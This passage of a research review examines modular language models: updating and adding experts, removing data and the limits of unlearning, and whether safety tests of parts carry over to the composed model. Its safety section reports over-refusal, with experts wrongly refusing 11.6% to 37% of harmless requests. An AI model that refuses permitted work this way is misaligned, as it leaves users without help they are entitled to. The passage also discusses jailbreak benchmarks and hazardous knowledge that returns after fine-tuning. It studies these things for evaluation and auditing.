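*MergeHEIR* (2026) describes a case in which one part behaves exactly as before. The models answer questions about images and share a frozen visual encoder, the component that turns an image into hidden states. The encoder comes first and receives only the image, so merging the language components does not change its output. Yet the merged model more often describes things that are not in the picture, because the later layers use the encoder's output differently. Keeping a part functionally independent is therefore not enough to preserve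 the behaviour of the whole model, and a safety test of the encoder alone would have missed the change.

A reliable measure of interference would let developers find such problems without retesting every ability, but none of these experiments provides one. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) tested a candidate that uses a merged model's output probabilities to estimate how strongly its two source models interact. The paper measured the damage separately, by how badly the merged model predicted text written by one of the original experts. In one set of tests, no version of the estimate reached a correlation of 0.3 with the damage, and the correlation was positive in some runs and negative in others.

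## Whether one part can be updated cheaply without disturbing the rest

Because the parts of a composed model affect one another, a developer who changes one part has to test every domain. Morrison and colleagues did this with BAR, in work the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2026. They replaced experts, added experts one at a time, and scored the whole model on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. BTS and EMO have had no comparable test.

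### How BAR trains and joins its experts

Each new BAR expert trains beside a frozen block, called the anchor, from the original 7-billion-parameter assistant. Training has up to three stages: mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens of text from the expert's domain, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. The mathematics and code experts go through all three, while the tool-use and safety experts go through only supervised fine-tuning.

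Morrison and colleagues found that freezing every shared layer, as FlexOlmo does, works for mid-training but not for the later stages. During fine-tuning they also train the embeddings, which turn each token into its first hidden state, and the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into probabilities. During RL they train all the shared layers, including attention.

Some experts learn little if the shared layers stay frozen. To call a tool, for example, the model must write special tokens that the original assistant never learned. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 with the embeddings and output layer unfrozen but 20.3 with them frozen, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. The mathematics expert's reward also stayed flat during RL when the shared layers were frozen. The team suspects that RL changes broad patterns of behaviour, which depend on attention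 as well as on the feed-forward blocks.

Because of this unfreezing, each expert finishes with its own version of the shared layers. BAR averages these versions, then trains the router on only 5% of the fine-tuning examples from all domains. If RL on mathematics raises one attention weight by 0.04 and it stays the same in the other three experts, the average rises by 0.01. Replacing the mathematics expert therefore also changes layers that the code expert uses, and the router changes too.

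The frozen anchor does not preserve the assistant's existing abilities on its own. When the mathematics expert was fine-tuned only on mathematics examples, the assistant's chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7, even with the anchor in place. Mixing in general examples from the assistant's own training brought the score back up to 40.9. Much of the protection therefore comes from training on old data again, which is also the standard remedy for forgetting in a single network.

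### Upgrading an expert

Morrison and colleagues upgraded two experts. They replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with RL, and they added RL to a mathematics expert whose training had previously stopped at fine-tuning. The table gives each expert's score in its own domain, first when it runs only with the anchor and then in the full five-expert model.

| Upgrade | With the anchor only | In the full model | Changes in other categories |
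|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.7 to 50.4 (+20.7) | 33.4 to 49.9 (+16.5) | −0.5 to +1.9 |
| Mathematics | 41.9 to 55.8 (+13.9) | 43.2 to 56.2 (+13.0) | −0.5 to +1.1 |

The gain from the code upgrade is a fifth smaller in the full model than in the expert alone, mostly because the full model was already better at code than the old expert. After the upgrade, the full model and the new expert score almost the same.

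The changes elsewhere are small enough to be noise. Two sets of results for the same five experts give code averages of 49.9 and 48.3, so a difference of a point or two means little. The upgrades changed the router and the averaged layers for every category, and none got measurably worse, which is good evidence for the supporters' claim.

### Adding experts one at a time

The additions had more side effects. Morrison and colleagues began with the original assistant and added the four experts in order, retraining the router each time.

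| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| + mathematics | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 38.9 |
| + code | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 42.3 |
| + tool use | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| + safety | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 49.1 |

Each expert greatly improves its own domain, and the gains in mathematics and code last. But the score for chat, which the original assistant was built for, falls by 10.2 points, despite the claim of "no degradation to existing domains" in the paper's abstract. Scores drop from 77.8 to 66.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 20.0 to 11.4 on AlpacaEval, which rates open-ended answers. Most of the loss occurs when the first two experts are added.

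The damage to chat seems to have happened while the experts were being trained, supposedly in isolation, rather than when they were joined. Each expert paired with the anchor already scored only 38 to 43 on chat before the team combined them. Full retraining also hurt chat, though less, leaving it at 43.2.

Tool use is a smaller example of the same problem. Its score fell from 25.3 to 19.9 before the tool-use expert was added. The frozen anchor did not preserve the assistant's existing ability to use tools. A model extended this way will probably lose some of any ability that has neither its own expert nor a place in the general training mix.

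The average mathematics score also stayed stable as the other three experts joined, but the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 40.0 to 31.6, while the score on GSM8K's school-level problems rose from 75.8 to 80.8. Averaging the shared layers may explain the fall, because the attention changes from RL on mathematics have full weight when mathematics is the only new domain, but only a quarter of that weight when there are four. Morrison and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, adding more domains would weaken the harder mathematical skills further.

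### What the additions cost

The argument that joint retraining requires quadratically more training depends on a developer repeating it for every new domain. For BAR's four domains, repeated joint retraining takes 10 units of domain training, while training separate experts takes 4.

Few developers would retrain everything for each addition, however, if they could wait and add several domains together. If $k$ domains arrive in batches of $b$, joint retraining costs

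$$\frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{k}{b} + 1\right)$$

Two batches of two domains cost 6 units, and one batch of four costs 4, the same as separate training.

Each unit of training also takes more compute in BAR, because every token passes through the anchor as well as the new block. The published sizes of FlexOlmo, a model from the same family, imply about 4.3 billion parameters for each set of feed-forward blocks and 3 billion for the shared layers. Training a new block alongside the anchor therefore means running about 11.6 billion parameters, 1.6 times the 7.3 billion in an ordinary model. The true ratio for training is lower, since frozen weights need no updates, and Morrison and colleagues call the increase moderate. At the upper limit of 1.6, four experts take as much compute as 6.4 ordinary units. BAR then uses clearly less compute if domains arrive one by one, roughly breaks even if they arrive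 in two batches, and uses more if they all arrive together.

The saving is more dependable for upgrades. Replacing the code expert in a four-domain model takes at most 1.6 units, while retraining all four domains takes 4. Retraining them together also requires developers to balance the domains' data, which can take many trial runs. Developers still have to retrain the router on data from every domain after each change, but this takes so little data that it hardly affects the total.

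Replacing the anchor reverses the advantage. Each expert was trained to work with a particular anchor, so switching to a better base model requires retraining all of them. This takes up to 6.4 units for four domains, compared with 4 for joint training. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It matters a good deal because developers often replace their base models.

### Making room for a new expert in the router

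A standard router has to learn from scratch when to use a new expert. Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Nexus*, give it a head start. They run each domain's training text through a separate embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that reflect its subject, and average the results into one vector $d_i$ for the domain. A small trained network $P$ converts this vector into the expert's row of the router, and the router compares each row with the token's hidden state $h$:

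$$e_i = P(d_i), \qquad s_i = \text{softmax}_i(h \cdot e_i)$$

$P$ has learned from the first experts how subjects relate to hidden states, so it can produce a reasonable row for a domain it was not trained on. The developer then adds the new expert's feed-forward blocks and mixes its other layers into the existing ones. If the model already has four experts, the new one gets a weight of one fifth in the mixture. A final round of training uses up to 1 billion tokens, half from the new domain and half from older data. The original joining stage used about 40 billion.

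Gritsch and colleagues added a code expert to a model built from a 2.8-billion-parameter seed, which already had experts for scientific papers, books, web pages and Wikipedia. After 1 billion tokens of training, the extended model's code score was 18.8% higher than that of a similar model whose router had started from scratch. Its general performance fell by 1.9%.

The result is less impressive in absolute terms. The seed scored 8.4, and the model dropped to 2.7 after the joining stage, which deliberately left out code. Adding the code expert, which scored 14.3 by itself, only brought the model back to about the seed's level. The addition therefore mainly restored a lost ability, and much of the expert's ability did not carry over. Poor routing is unlikely to be the main reason, since the router sent 69% of code tokens to the code expert. BAR's code expert, by contrast, lost almost nothing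 when it joined the others.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, calculate the router directly instead of training it. They collect hidden states from text whose domain they know, and find the matrix $W$ that best predicts the domain from the hidden state:

$$W = (A + \lambda I)^{-1} B, \qquad A = \sum_t h_t h_t^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_t h_t y_t^{\top}$$

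Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$, $y_t$ has a 1 in the position of the token's domain and 0 elsewhere, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. $A$ and $B$ are sums over tokens, so the developer can add a domain by adding its terms to $A$ and $B$ and solving for $W$ again, without reprocessing any old text.

If the shared layers never change, adding experts one at a time produces the same router as adding them all at once, and the experiments confirmed this. Results were less stable when Fanì and Ersoy updated the average of the shared layers with each new expert, because the old sums had been computed from hidden states that the model no longer produced. Freezing the shared layers keeps router updates exact, but it prevented BAR's experts from learning tool use or benefiting from RL.

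The calculated router can still work well. One combined model was built from four experts of 3 billion parameters each, whose shared layers had been averaged once. With a calculated router, it kept an average of 96.8% of the experts' own scores, compared with 76.9% with a briefly trained router. The calculated router's weakest domain was instruction following, at 86.9%, which resembles BAR's trouble with chat.

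The soft prompts in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* need no router because they go before a frozen model's input. Each addition raised the average score over four domains, from 50.4 to 61.0, 61.7, 63.7 and finally 67.8, although some additions lowered individual scores. Distilling all four specialists into one network also gave an average of 67.8, but a developer must repeat that distillation for every new specialist.

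New prompts fit in less well when they were trained alongside the existing ones than when they were trained alone. Training each new prompt with the earlier, frozen prompts in place gave a final average of 65.2. Adding the second prompt lowered the score for following instructions from 66.7 to 52.7, although the first prompt had not changed. Unlike these, the prompts trained alone had unrelated text placed before them in half of their examples, so they learned to work in varied contexts. They still depend on one base model, and a new base model requires new prompts, just as a new anchor requires new experts in BAR.

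### Updating a single network

Joint retraining takes more compute than any other way of updating a single network, so separate experts would show smaller savings in compute against a good method of continued training. Morrison and colleagues tested one form of continued training, in which a single network learned the new domains in sequence. It scored 45.3 overall, 3.8 points below BAR. But it didn't get the mid-training that BAR's mathematics and code experts received, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from keeping the experts separate.

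Better methods have appeared since 2025. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies on-policy distillation with one model as both teacher and student. The only difference is that the teacher has a worked example in its prompt. The example changes the model's behaviour only slightly, so training the student to match the teacher disturbs its old abilities less. On a tool-use test, adding the example to the prompt raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%.

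Shenfeld and colleagues used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began. The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, which is more than the extra computation needed to train beside BAR's anchor, but the finished model is no larger or slower. A 3-billion-parameter model learned too little from examples to be a useful teacher, and the method struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. The experiment also covered only three skills, so it doesn't show how well the method handles a longer sequence.

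Other results on self-distillation are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained with a related method, SDPO, learned programming with less damage to its other abilities than a standard form of RL caused. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes SDPO as strong for specialisation but fragile for continual learning. I give more weight to the second paper because the favourable result comes from learning a single new task, which is an easier test than a series of updates.

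Companies that distil several specialists into one network have a different version of the problem, because the final stage changes weights that all the domains share. *UP-MOPD* (2026) explains that even when developers choose an update that should hurt no domain, the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales the change to each weight, and the rescaled step can make one domain worse. The paper proposes correcting the step after the rescaling. The losses can be small. In a test with five domains, the method in *Branch and Consolidate* kept 97.5% of the specialists' gains.

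Part of the benefit of separate modules may also come simply from freezing the general model. Schafhalter and colleagues measured how well their models predicted literary English after training on mathematics and code. The model with frozen general layers and two separately trained modules got 49.5% of tokens right, and the fully retrained model got 48.0%. Two modules trained on both domains together also got 49.5%, so training the modules separately made no difference to retention.

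Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the longest series of updates in *TiC-LM*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They used 110 billion tokens for the first month and about 3 billion for each later month. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data, using 2.6 times as many tokens in total.

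The best version of continued training used old text for half of each month's training data and lowered the learning rate over the years. On text from earlier months, it matched the retrained models almost exactly. On text from the current month, its perplexity was 1.6% above that of a reference model trained on the whole period, while the retrained models averaged 3.8% above, partly because they were often out of date. Without the old text, perplexity on earlier months rose to 8.5% above the reference. The best version did worse on 22 general tests, scoring 49.3 against 50.6 for the last model trained from scratch.

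These results weaken the claim that a single network must retrain on everything to stay current. But Li, Armandpour and colleagues also found that old text helped with one programming library and hurt with another. For the documentation of NumPy, a long-established library, it lowered the model's perplexity from 7.3% above the reference to 3.9% above. For PyTorch, a newer library, it raised perplexity from 0.2% below the reference to 3.3% above. A single network has one training mixture for both libraries, a difficulty that separate experts might avoid by each having their own. However, the study tested no modular model, and the two libraries appear together in so much code that they would be hard to assign to different experts.

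## Whether removing a part removes what its data taught

A model's maintainers may also need to remove data, for example when a newspaper's licence expires or a hospital withdraws its records. A jointly trained network has no obvious part to delete. Shi and colleagues, at Ai2 and elsewhere, designed FlexOlmo to give each data owner a part that can be removed. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, said that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning while the model is in use (Ai2, 2025).

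### How FlexOlmo keeps data owners apart

Every owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens of web text. The owner freezes all of it. In each of the 32 layers, the owner then adds a feed-forward block, which becomes the owner's expert, and a matching row in the router. Only these additions change during training on 50 billion tokens of private text, and the text never leaves the owner's computers. (In the experiments, Shi and colleagues played all the owners themselves, using seven collections such as news, Reddit posts and mathematics.)

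The router row's initial value is the average of the vectors that a separate embedding model produces from 1,000 of the owner's documents, so text on similar subjects tends to score highly from the beginning. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that this average reveals information about the private data to whoever receives the row. Training changes the row before the owner shares it, which probably obscures the average without erasing it.

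During training, a token with hidden state $x$ receives one score for the public expert and one for the expert of owner $i$:

$$s_{\text{pub}} = r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x, \qquad s_i = r_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Here $r_{\text{pub}}$ and $r_i$ are the two router rows, and $b_i$ is a negative number called the bias. Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 and the bias is −0.5. If $r_i \cdot x$ is 2.3 for a token, the new expert scores 1.8 and ranks below the public one, but if $r_i \cdot x$ is 2.8, it scores 2.3 and ranks above. The bias forces the row to pick out text that is distinctly the owner's, which matters later, when the expert competes with other owners' experts as well as the public one. Leaving out the bias lowered the combined model's average score by 0.9 points.

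Joining the parts takes no training. The maintainer places all the blocks side by side in each layer and stacks their rows into one router. With seven owners and the public model, each layer has eight experts, and each token goes to the four with the highest scores.

### Why deletion can be exact

Let $\theta_{\text{pub}}$ be the public model, $D_i$ the data of owner $i$, and $z_i$ the random choices made in training, such as the order of the documents. The owner's training procedure $T$ produces the expert $E_i$ and its row:

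$$(E_i, r_i) = T(\theta_{\text{pub}}, D_i, z_i)$$

The joined model for a set of owners $S$ is then a fixed combination of these pieces:

$$M_S = J\big(\theta_{\text{pub}}, \{(E_i, r_i) : i \in S\}\big)$$

If owner $j$ leaves, the maintainer deletes $E_j$ and $r_j$. The remaining model combines only the other owners' parts and does not depend on $D_j$, so it is the same model the maintainer would have built if owner $j$ had never joined. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, sets this standard for exact removal, requiring the model to be as if the data had never been used in training.

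The argument assumes that $\theta_{\text{pub}}$ doesn't depend on $D_j$, the same condition that applies to the seed model in BTM. Shi and colleagues tried to meet this condition by using a classifier to remove news and creative writing from the public web text. Opting out can't remove what the public model learned from any article the classifier missed.

Exact removal guarantees that none of the remaining weights were trained on the removed data, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the answers. When the news row is removed, tokens that would have gone to the news expert go to the next-best expert, and later layers receive different hidden states. The guarantee also applies only to an owner's data as a whole. If one patient asks a hospital to delete a record, the hospital has to retrain its expert without that record or withdraw the expert entirely.

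### Where a trace can remain

The conclusions in this section follow from the models' designs, and no experiment in the FlexOlmo, BAR or BTS papers tests them. Removing a part is not guaranteed to remove what its data taught if any remaining weight was trained on that data.

This can happen in FlexOlmo itself. Shi and colleagues offer an optional last step that tunes the router on 5 billion tokens of public text. A small classifier, trained to tell an owner's documents from public ones, selects the public documents that most resemble the owner's, so the selection depends on the private data. If the news owner later leaves, the other router rows keep the adjustments from being tuned alongside the news row on news-like text.

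The trace is probably faint, because the tuned rows hold only about a million numbers (eight rows of 4,096 in each of 32 layers) and those numbers only choose experts. Still, the remaining model is not exactly the one that would have existed without the news owner. A maintainer can make the match exact by going back to the untuned rows, which lowers the average score by about 1 point, or by repeating the tuning without the departed owner. Only the untuned version therefore lets an owner opt out completely with no further training.

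In BAR the trace is larger, because the router and the shared layers that Morrison and colleagues average have learned from the experts' domains. Deleting the mathematics expert leaves its share of the average in place. But Fanì and Ersoy point out that a plain average is reversible. If $\bar\theta$ is the average over $D$ experts and $\theta_j$ is the departing expert's version, the average without it is

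$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\,\bar\theta - \theta_j}{D - 1}$$

In the earlier example, RL on mathematics raised an averaged weight by 0.01, and the formula subtracts that 0.01. A BAR maintainer who has kept each expert's own shared layers could therefore remove an expert exactly by recomputing the average without it and training a new router on the remaining domains.

Fanì and Ersoy say that their method, which calculates the router from stored sums, allows "perfect machine unlearning". But when the shared layers change, the stored sums no longer match the model's hidden states, the same problem that arises when adding experts. The maintainer then has to do more than subtract the deleted domain's terms, and must run the other domains' text through the newly averaged layers to recompute the sums.

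BTS's stitch layers also learned from every specialist's domain. Exact removal requires training new stitch layers from scratch, because further training of the old ones could leave some influence from the removed domain. Even in BTM, removal can be inexact. In the experiment with 64 domains, new specialists started from an average of existing ones, so deleting an early specialist doesn't remove its influence on the later ones built from it.

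| Design | What can keep a trace after deletion | What exact removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, untuned router | Nothing | Deletion only |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | The remaining router rows | Restoring or retuning the rows |
| BTM | Specialists that started from the deleted one | Retraining those specialists |
| BAR | Averaged shared layers and the router | A new average and a new router |
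| BTS | Stitch layers | New stitch layers |
| BTX | The entire network | Repeating the joint stage |

### The opt-out and extraction tests

Shi and colleagues tested one removal, taking the news expert out of the eight-expert model. A chart of the result, reproduced in The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*, shows that the score on news writing fell and the scores on general multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics hardly changed.

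This is useful evidence that deletion does little harm elsewhere, though it comes from a single expert and is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. In the news test, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model grades the continuation's journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model, without any news expert, scored 76.0, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. A model can evidently write in the style of a news article without having learned from the archive, so an auditor can't use the score to determine whether particular facts or passages remain and has to rely on the derivation instead.

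In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues measured how much private text someone could extract while the expert was still in place. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

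| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Dense model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert | 0.7% |

In a check of whether the method could detect memorised text, it extracted 60% of the documents in a small dataset from a model that had been trained on them 100 times.

The combined model leaked less than half as much as the dense specialist, but seven times as much as the public model. At that rate, an attacker who knew the opening of each of a hospital's million records could recover about 7,000 of them. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights.

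They also expect the mathematics result to be close to the worst case, because they describe the mathematics collection as their smallest and the expert saw it about three times. But their data table lists 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion from Reddit. An expert trained on 50 billion tokens of Reddit data would have seen each document about five times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

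The experiment did not test extraction after an opt-out. The derivation implies that a FlexOlmo with an untuned router and no mathematics expert should reveal nothing learned from the mathematics collection. It could still produce some of the same text, as the public model did for 0.1% of the documents. Shi and colleagues examined those cases and found that the openings largely determined the text that followed.

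### Text that comes back without its source

Deleting a passage from the training data doesn't always stop a model from reproducing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages.

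The exact filter had left in near-duplicates and shorter fragments, which explained many of these cases. Others were predictable sequences, such as counting. With a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and again found that it could complete a significant fraction of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues started from passages that a model had already memorised, and people tend to copy such passages widely, so the 40% doesn't apply to ordinary text.

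Retraining from scratch without the data is the strictest form of removal, so deleting a FlexOlmo expert can't do better. If a newspaper withdraws its archive, the model may still have learned a story from other sites that reprinted it or Reddit users who quoted it at length. An opt-out removes only the owner's contribution, though the owner may have wanted to remove the information itself.

Deletion also doesn't remove older copies of a model that people have already saved. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that someone who has kept the earlier version can recover more of the deleted text by using both versions together than by using the earlier one alone.

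### Removing data from a model without separate owners

The oldest exact method for other models is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy after each slice. To delete data, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the last copy saved before that data was used.

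According to *SoK*, using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but it leaves each model with less data and the developer with more models to train and store. The reduction is also smaller when requests are spread across shards. With 20 shards, one request affects one model, trained on 5% of the data. Requests from 20 people whose data lies in random shards would affect about 13 models on average ($20 \times (1 - 0.95^{20})$).

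*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says such methods are rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and special training pipelines they require. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most versions for language models cover only the further training of an existing model. FlexOlmo has the same limit, since nothing can be removed from its public model, which was trained on a trillion tokens. FlexOlmo is close to SISA with one shard per owner, which suits requests from whole institutions and avoids the problem of scattered requests. Its experts work together inside one network instead of each answering alone.

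Most research on single networks uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights until the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. The knowledge often comes back. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports retraining "unlearned" models on some of the forgotten facts and then testing them on others. On facts from the original training, the models recovered more than 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned anything. Since the retraining did not include the tested facts, the models must have kept most of them.

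Training on harmless text can bring back knowledge that was removed from a model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text about other people revived the forgotten answers when it had the same format as those answers, while text about the same people in a different format did not. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a newer method that resists relearning more than earlier methods do, but less than retraining without the data.

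In the most recent large comparison, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models still knew hazardous biology after unlearning. The test used four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. They then fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences. RMU, one of the strongest existing unlearning methods, scrambles the hidden states that unwanted text produces.

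| Model | Original score | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | REX, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1, 78.3 | 32.4, 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4, 82.0 | 29.6, 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2, 60.8 | 33.6, 41.3 |

Qwen3.5 regained seven-eighths of what RMU had removed. It regained less on cybersecurity questions, where its score started at 57.6, fell to 27.5 after RMU, and then rose to 40.6.

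REX, Jin and colleagues' own method, tries to create a removable part in a network that has already finished joint training. It adds eight experts to every layer, steers hazardous text towards them, and trains the original experts on general text alone. The developer then deletes the new experts. In Intern-S2, deletion alone lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3, little more than a quarter of the way to the score expected from guessing. The original experts, attention and other shared layers still held the rest of the knowledge, and Jin and colleagues needed a light round of RMU to suppress it. Because the parts that stayed had learned from the hazardous text, this is direct evidence that FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on the remaining parts never having trained on the removed data.

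Jin and colleagues measured REX after fine-tuning the model with the removable experts attached, so that those experts could absorb any hazardous learning, and then deleting them. A developer can do this before release. The REX figures don't show what happens when an outsider fine-tunes the public version, which no longer has those experts. The RMU figures do cover that case.

GRAM, which sets aside neurons for sensitive subjects from the start of training, gives stronger results but no exact guarantee. In the 800-million-parameter model, about half of the sensitive batches also updated the general weights, so deleting a subject's neurons leaves some trace of the subject by design. Roland and colleagues therefore compared GRAM with separate models that had never seen the sensitive text. When they fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject, GRAM resisted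 learning it about as well as the separate models did, and much better than a network that had been trained on the subject and then made to unlearn it. This is the right comparison because any model can learn a subject from enough new text, even one that never knew it.

GRAM and FlexOlmo both need someone to sort the data before training begins. If a newspaper finds its archive in an ordinary jointly trained model, it can ask only for full retraining or for a method whose effects may not last.

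## Whether checking the parts tells an auditor about the whole

An auditor who has tested every specialist alone would like to rely on those results for any model built from them. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) makes the strongest claim that this works. The paper connects five frozen language models and trains only the links between them. It argues that because no model's weights changed, the safety and alignment properties from earlier training "are preserved in the composed system".

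In their system, three small models read a question, and trained projections turn their hidden states into one shared vector. Two larger models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, receive this vector three quarters of the way through their layers:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, z$$

Here $h$ is the larger model's own hidden state, $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length, $z$ is the shared vector scaled to the right size, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is mixed in. A small trained component then takes input from both larger models and picks one of four answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the system scored 87.3%, while the best of the five models scored 75.9% on its own.

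The paper reports no safety test, and an ordinary one would not work on this system, which can only choose among four answers and cannot refuse. But one of the paper's accuracy experiments counts against the claim. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% with $\alpha$ between 0.10 and 0.50, but fell to 24.4%, about the same as guessing, with $\alpha$ at 0.75. The frozen weights were identical in all these runs, so freezing did not preserve even the models' ability to answer science questions, and there is no obvious reason it would protect refusals better.

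### What the claim assumes

To conclude that the whole model is safe because its parts are, an auditor has to assume that each part receives hidden states like those in its tests. The BTS and BAR experiments showed that other specialists can alter those states. Armstrong and colleagues themselves cite work that changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its hidden states, without changing its weights.

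Checks on the parts apply to the composed model only if it also uses each part in the way that made that part safe. A model refuses by writing a refusal, but the final component in this system reads the larger models' hidden states and does not use the text they would have written. The links and the final component also add 17.6 million trained parameters that belong to none of the five models, so tests of those models do not cover them.

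The whole may be unsafe even if every part behaves exactly as it did alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that components can together become capable of something forbidden even when none of them can do it alone.

### Safety scores in BAR

BAR provides the best evidence on how often these assumptions fail in practice, because Morrison and colleagues measured safety for each expert paired with the anchor and for several combinations. Their score averages five benchmarks. Four measure how well a model refuses harmful requests, and the fifth, part of WildJailbreak, measures how often it answers harmless ones.

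The safety expert scored 94.6 when paired only with the anchor, and the full model with all four experts scored 94.0. This supports the claim that test results carry over to the full model. The expert's main fault also carried over. The expert wrongly refused 11.6% of the harmless requests, and the full model refused 12.0%. Before the safety expert was added, the model refused only 1.2%.

The change was somewhat larger on HarmBench, one of the tests of harmful requests, than in the averages. The safety expert failed on 7.2% of its requests and the full model on 10.0%. A second evaluation of the same five experts gave a failure rate of 10.9%, so the difference is probably real, though small.

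An auditor who expected only the safety expert to affect safety would have been badly wrong, however. Adding just the mathematics expert raised the initial model's score from 51.3 to 69.5. On DAN, a set of prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules, the score rose from 13.3 to 58.3. The main reason is the general instruction examples in the mathematics expert's fine-tuning data, which also kept its chat score from collapsing. Morrison and colleagues report each expert's safety score with and without them:

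| Expert, paired with the anchor | Domain examples only | Domain and general examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 72.7 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 |

Training on mathematics examples alone lowered the model's safety score below its initial 51.3, even with the frozen anchor in place. Adding general examples raised it above 51.3. The code and tool-use experts also improved on 51.3 without general examples, so those examples don't explain all of the gains. Trained on tool use alone, the tool-use expert scored 89.1 on HarmBench but refused 37% of the harmless requests. Part of its improvement is therefore misleading, since it seems to have become less willing to answer anything.

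The label "mathematics" therefore describes an expert's purpose but doesn't limit what the expert changes. An auditor needs the full list of training data, including whatever the developers added to keep the expert generally competent.

The separate experts' scores also give only a rough prediction of how the smaller combinations will score. The mathematics and code experts scored 75.4 and 75.3 when each was paired with the anchor, but 72.4 together. With the tool-use expert added, the model scored 74.9, although that expert had scored 79.1 by itself. These shortfalls may be noise, since Morrison and colleagues list the mathematics expert and anchor twice, at 75.4 and 69.5, probably because they retrained the router in between. With errors of that size, an auditor can predict that a model will score near 75 rather than near 94, but can't certify that it meets a strict threshold.

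### Predicting side effects before joining

A better test of the auditor's method is to write down a composed model's expected side effects before building it. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) did this with small modules for two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. An AI agent wrote the modules directly as new attention heads and neurons, without the usual training. Each module handles one narrow task, such as multiplying long numbers or keeping track of objects that people swap. A gate multiplies the module's output, and the gate is exactly zero unless the prompt resembles the task's format.

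The measure of side effects was KL divergence, the same measure of difference between two sets of next-token probabilities that distillation reduces. If $D_i$ is the average divergence that module $i$ causes by itself on unrelated text, the prediction for the composed model was

$$\hat{D} = \sum_i D_i$$

together with no effect on 23 tests unrelated to the modules' tasks. The composed Qwen model had five modules and the Gemma model had four.

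Both predictions held. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, the divergence was exactly zero for both models. On five of the 23 tests, each composed model gave the same answer as the original to all 15,845 questions. On the other 18, it got the same questions right and wrong. Meanwhile, the Qwen model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning tasks most of the modules were written for, rose from 19.95 to 41.05.

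This is the clearest case of a successful prediction from parts to whole, but the test was easy. Every module in the two models had a measured divergence of zero, so the sum was also zero. The experiment shows that modules with no measured divergence can still have none when combined, but an auditor of larger specialists would also need to know whether side effects add up when there are some, which this experiment doesn't show.

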